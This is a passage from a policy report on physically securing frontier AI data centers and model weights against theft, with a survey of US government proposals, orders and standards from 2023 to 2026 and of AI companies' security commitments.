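| Protected cables | Changed: cap on outgoing data | Kept, with strict limits on outgoing data | Changed: conduit for encrypted traffic too | Changed: encrypted links between chips |

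## Policy proposals and government action, 2023 to 2026

No company has to build to any of the designs described so far, and companies will do so only if they think the protection is worth the cost, or if the government pays for it or requires it. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have proposed many government actions. Officials have responded with orders, plans, drafts and purchasing rules, but they have not required any company to keep its commercial model weights in a SCIF.

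### First steps in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would limit access to unreleased model weights and store them securely, though each company could decide what that meant. Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, including by physical measures, but it set no minimum standard. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to notes to the US Code published by Counsel Stack.

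Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays, that AI companies could not keep their secrets from China. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks, and guarded and fortified like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs, hold clearances and accept constant monitoring, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep testing the defenses. Aschenbrenner doubted that private companies could do this alone, and expected a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not say which SCIF rules a data center should follow or what following them would cost.

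The Commerce Department also began asking about the subject in 2024, when NTIA, its telecommunications agency, sought advice on how the government could help data centers grow safely. NTIA's *Request For Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* proposed no rules.

### Who would pay, and who would check

Nevo proposes that the government itself build SL5 data centers, in three stages:

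1. The Defense and Energy Departments and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, would study whether such a facility is feasible and whether existing buildings could be converted.
2. One of the two departments would run small pilot sites that use finished models but do not train new ones.
3. The government would build full-scale sites and own them, but run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

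The third stage would cost tens of billions of dollars. Most of that would probably pay for ordinary buildings and chips, because at Epoch AI's rates the example campus would cost about $32 billion before any extra security. The pilots are better value. Nevo suggests that they could house a model whose dangers became clear only after training. Even a small site could do this, since a single rack may be enough to run a leading model.

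Nevo's plan also covers software, hardware and staff. The government would help chip makers use its techniques for resisting tampering and controlling emissions, some of which it has been reluctant to share. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems, including break-ins. Companies would get help screening employees, which Nevo says may require changes to employment law.

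The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked for less. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It has four recommendations for Western governments, with suggestions for how the United States could carry them out:

- **Write a standard.** NIST would start with current best practice and add protection against states in later phases.
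- **Fund research.** The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would appoint two program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains.
- **Share reports of breaches and near misses.** The Department of Homeland Security would include AI data centers in its planned reporting rule or set up a voluntary scheme.
- **Move supply chains out of China.** The Commerce Department would map the parts that data centers buy there and discourage companies from using them.

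Under this plan, the government would fund research rather than buildings. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich support the third recommendation by citing a significant 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company chose not to report to the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone. They also say today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks.

IAPS suggests making companies comply through federal purchasing rules, export requirements and trade rules on Chinese parts. Nevo leaves open whether companies would have to adopt the new protections. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to get developers to improve their security. They studied seven sets of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government,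 AI companies and cybersecurity.

| Approach | Who must comply | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk models | A new Commerce Department institute, through inspections and simulated attacks | Fines, suspension of operations, public disclosure |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that supply federal agencies | Outside assessors, under an existing program for approving cloud services | Loss of authorization |
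| Industry certification | Companies that join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of certification, public disclosure |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Nobody, though the government may offer tests and vetting | None |

The strictest approach, from Mitch and colleagues, would still not require a SCIF. They want its top tier to resist attacks by states, but they set that tier's requirements at roughly security levels 3 and 4 (SL3 and SL4) in RAND's benchmarks. RAND calls for SCIF-level protection only at SL5.

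The top tier would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If each of the example campus's 460,000 GPUs sustained 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the campus would reach that threshold in about two and a half days, so any company that trained a model on such a campus would fall into the top tier.

The proposed fines are a weaker deterrent than their size suggests. A critical violation might cost $10 million plus $5 million a day, but the computing hardware on the example campus loses about $12 million in value each day. An owner who had to shut down the whole campus to fix a fault might prefer to pay the fine. The power to suspend operations would be a much stronger deterrent.

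Other proposals would change how the government classifies the AI industry. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that AI has no formal status as critical infrastructure and so lacks the protection standards and information sharing its importance warrants. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports a call for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to lead the new sector. The designation would give companies access to federal services and tools, but would not by itself set a standard for their buildings. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a six-layer framework in which physical access is one layer.

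### Data centers on federal land

Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, explains that agencies had to find suitable federal land, invite proposals and lease the land to developers. The order called for at least three sites each from the Defense and Energy Departments.

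The order required applicants to describe their security measures, including limits on the people and materials that could enter. Developers would also have had to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that expressly covered model weights. This is probably the closest a president has come to requiring physical protection for a private company's weights, although the order did not call for SCIFs.

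On July 23, 2025, six months after Biden's order was issued, President Trump revoked it, including its security terms. He did so in Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House justified the revocation in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) by saying that Biden's order would have burdened developers with diversity and climate requirements.

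The new order offers loans, grants and tax incentives to several kinds of project, including data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also opens military land to developers, subject to "security and force protection considerations". That condition protects the base from the developer but does not protect the developer's model weights from espionage.

The Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases. Both were offering the land to private developers, and a tenant that wanted a SCIF would still need an agency to sponsor it.

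Federal land could make a secure campus easier to build. A guarded site might count as security in depth. The Savannah River Site covers about 310 square miles, so a developer could in principle put a data hall 3 kilometers from the boundary. Under the inverse-square law, a receiver there would pick up a signal 20 dB weaker than one at a fence 300 meters away. The added distance helps only if someone has the authority to search the land in between, which a lease could provide.

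### The AI Action Plan and NIST's draft

On the day he revoked Biden's order, President Trump also released *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. These were to withstand attacks by the most capable states, because AI would probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead the work on new technical standards, with help from industry. The plan separately told agencies to help AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

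The administration therefore wanted to protect government data through new building standards and private model weights through cooperation. AI companies might benefit from the standards, but the plan would not require them to adopt any.

A year later, NIST published SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, and cited the plan's call for standards. The draft builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, which divides a system into four zones for access, management, computing and storage. It compares AI data centers with supercomputers in each zone, lists the threats and suggests remedies.

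They find that the access zone is much more exposed in an AI data center because it must answer requests from the public and exchange data with outside systems. Training one model across several sites adds risk because attackers can target the links between the sites. Tampered firmware is among the most serious threats because it can remain even after a server's software is completely reinstalled. Remedies include continuously checking every user and device, confidential computing, and requiring human approval for critical actions such as releasing a model.

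The draft offers almost no guidance on building design. Its brief discussion of side channels covers matters such as leaks between customers who share hardware, not radio signals that reach the street. Its most relevant suggestion for physical security is that some high-security sites could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. Guo and Tomlinson leave questions about the building and its staff to a related effort.

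That effort had at least begun by July 2026, when NIST's workshop included a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data center security standard and a discussion session on construction, physical security and personnel. An ODNI official gave the opening remarks. Coordination with ODNI would be useful because its counterintelligence center, NCSC, was already drafting ICS 705-05 for classified data centers. If the two efforts produce different requirements, a company with both commercial and classified work could have to meet different federal standards in neighboring data halls.

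Comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a revision since. In September NIST released a draft of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which covers building automation and door access systems. The guide could help a data center owner protect cooling and power controls, but NIST did not write it specifically for AI data centers.

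### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

Five months before NIST's draft, the Foundation for American Innovation examined where widely used standards would fail in a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. The standards it reviewed included NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls.

The foundation concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training. They do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, and they lack a common vocabulary for events such as theft of model weights or sabotage of a training run. Responding to an attack is also harder, because isolating the affected machines may stop a training run and waste expensive computing time.

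The foundation's summary makes four near-term recommendations. Owners should build on NIST's controls, isolate the management network, strongly protect checkpoint storage, and prepare response plans for attacks specific to AI. None of these covers construction or emissions, although the foundation lists weak emissions controls as a gap. For now, a company that wants detailed public rules on those subjects has little choice but to borrow from the Tech Spec or the SL5 draft.

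Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes requirements from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, for access control, data protection and the integrity of AI computing platforms. IAPS's statement that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers therefore needs some qualification, but ETSI's requirements cover the computing platform, not the building around it.

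### Federal contracts and voluntary agreements

Congress has acted mainly through government procurement. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must address theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks, with stricter rules for the systems that attackers want most. The framework could eventually require frontier developers with defense contracts to protect their model weights, but the law does not prescribe SCIF construction.

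The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill from June 2025, would have required the NSA to describe how the government might build advanced AI in its own highly secure environment, including how it would vet staff and protect weights. The defense act adopted part of this idea by directing the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. Neither measure ordered or funded the construction of a facility.

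NIST's voluntary guidance could also become mandatory for some companies. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that SP 800-53 began as a NIST publication and that many federal contractors must now follow it. Wiley helps companies comment on such drafts, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but its example of SP 800-53 is accurate.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to strengthen federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order favors voluntary measures and disclaims any authority to require licenses or permits for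 developing AI models. Requiring a company to have an accredited building before it trains a model would amount to such a permit requirement, so it would probably need a new law.

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could cover access to model weights or data halls, but the reported terms do not mention buildings, clearances or electromagnetic emissions.

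### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, when it released a new model. Mitch and colleagues note that the company could not rule out that the model might help someone develop biological weapons. Among other measures, Anthropic required two people to approve access to the weights and limited outgoing data. The measures were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state operations.

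Google ties its security to RAND's levels. Nevo criticizes the company for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, because SL2 would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider. Google's February 2025 framework recommends higher levels for some other dangers, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

In a 2024 article on infrastructure for advanced AI, OpenAI discussed physical security measures including fortified data centers, constant monitoring, a two-person rule and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. These closely resemble SCIF rules, but OpenAI presented them as areas for investment and research, not as commitments. Nevo found no concrete security commitments in the company's 2025 safety framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical attacks much more likely.

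Other developers promised less. Mitch and colleagues found that companies used different tests and thresholds to decide when a model needed more security, and that some were less open about their plans. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time had dismissed fears of catastrophic AI as "preposterously ridiculous". Companies often revise these policies and can weaken them because they are not legally binding.

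### Delay and cost

Critics worry that strict security would slow American companies while Chinese competitors operated without it. Mitch and colleagues take this concern seriously and add that small firms would suffer most. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees already find the rules for classified contracts a serious obstacle.

Nevo replies that the government should first develop the tools for SL5 and decide later whether to use them, since preparing the option would not slow anyone down. This is a good argument for research, pilot sites and early design choices, but a company would still be delayed once it had to move its models and staff into a secure site. Nevo also expects companies to underinvest in security if the choice is left to them, because a theft would harm the public as well as the company, and because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals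 that do not.

Delay is a stronger objection than cost, since a year of idle hardware on the example campus would cost more than the secure construction. IAPS argues that owners should build security in from the start because adding it later is harder and more expensive. This is more urgent because companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so many campuses may be finished before any standard exists.

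### Foreign-born researchers

The government normally gives only US citizens access to SCI. MacroPolo, a research group, found that among leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those from China have since become citizens, but a rule that all frontier research must happen in accredited SCIFs would still exclude many people the companies depend on. Some might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad, which would defeat part of the rule's purpose.

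A company could avoid much of this loss by separating the data halls from the research offices. Technicians who handle the racks would undergo the strictest checks, while researchers would use the machines through terminals that cannot export weights. Aschenbrenner's plan does not allow this separation, because he wants to protect research ideas as well as weights. Nevo's call for a screening system that balances security against hiring is more workable. He cites nuclear power as a precedent for special vetting rules.

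### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Classified work is hard for outsiders to check. The public evidence on emissions comes largely from university researchers who could buy a GPU and publish their results. IAPS notes that these researchers already struggle to study AI hardware because its design is proprietary. If companies also classified their security tests, they might repeat one another's mistakes. The public would have to take their word, or the government's, that a dangerous model was under control.

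Mitch and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Under their strictest approach, employees could report violations confidentially, and the regulator would publish a yearly report of common failures without naming the companies. Outside safety researchers could also test models inside the facility, as some already propose. But readers of the report could not tell which companies had weak security, and an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish is not fully independent.

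A company could closely guard its model weights in a secure building and still publish its safety tests, its incident reports and the general design of its defenses.

### Government control

A government that owns the site can decide who uses it and for what. Aschenbrenner accepts this because he expects the government to lead the work anyway. Nevo's public-private partnership would leave companies with more say, but officials would still control a building that a company might need to train its best model. Ordinary accreditation raises a milder version of the same problem, since an accrediting official can stop the work by suspending approval.

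Industry certification would limit the government's direct role. Mitch and colleagues rate it only medium to low for both security and compliance, because companies could refuse to join or press for weak rules. They found that even in electricity and payment cards, where industry bodies write the rules, enforcement depended on government-authorized powers. As a safeguard, any of these approaches could let a company appeal a suspension to someone other than the official who ordered it.

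### Hackers and insiders

Perhaps the best objection to SCIF rules is that a thief is more likely to use software or an employee than to listen through a wall. Nevo agrees that these routes are likelier, writing that software flaws cause a major share of data intrusions, that some AI companies may have billions of lines of code to defend, and that people are among the most common targets. Threats to the control systems may also come through the network. *Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, cites warnings from US agencies that state-backed hackers are already positioning themselves inside critical infrastructure for future attacks.

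Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Thick walls and shielding would not have stopped him, but a SCIF's ban on outside connections might have. This suggests that the rules on computers and devices deserve more attention than the rules on construction.

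IAPS argues that governments should concentrate on the problems companies are least likely to solve alone, such as hardware tampering before delivery and emissions that leak information. A state that cannot get in through the network will try these routes next. Physical security therefore complements better software. IAPS also warns that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

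A company should decide which security measures to take first based on how long each takes and which attack is most likely. It can limit outgoing data, require two people for access to model weights, and fix software after a campus is running. But it has to decide where to put walls, pipes and cable routes before construction starts, even if it expects the first serious attack to come from a hacker.
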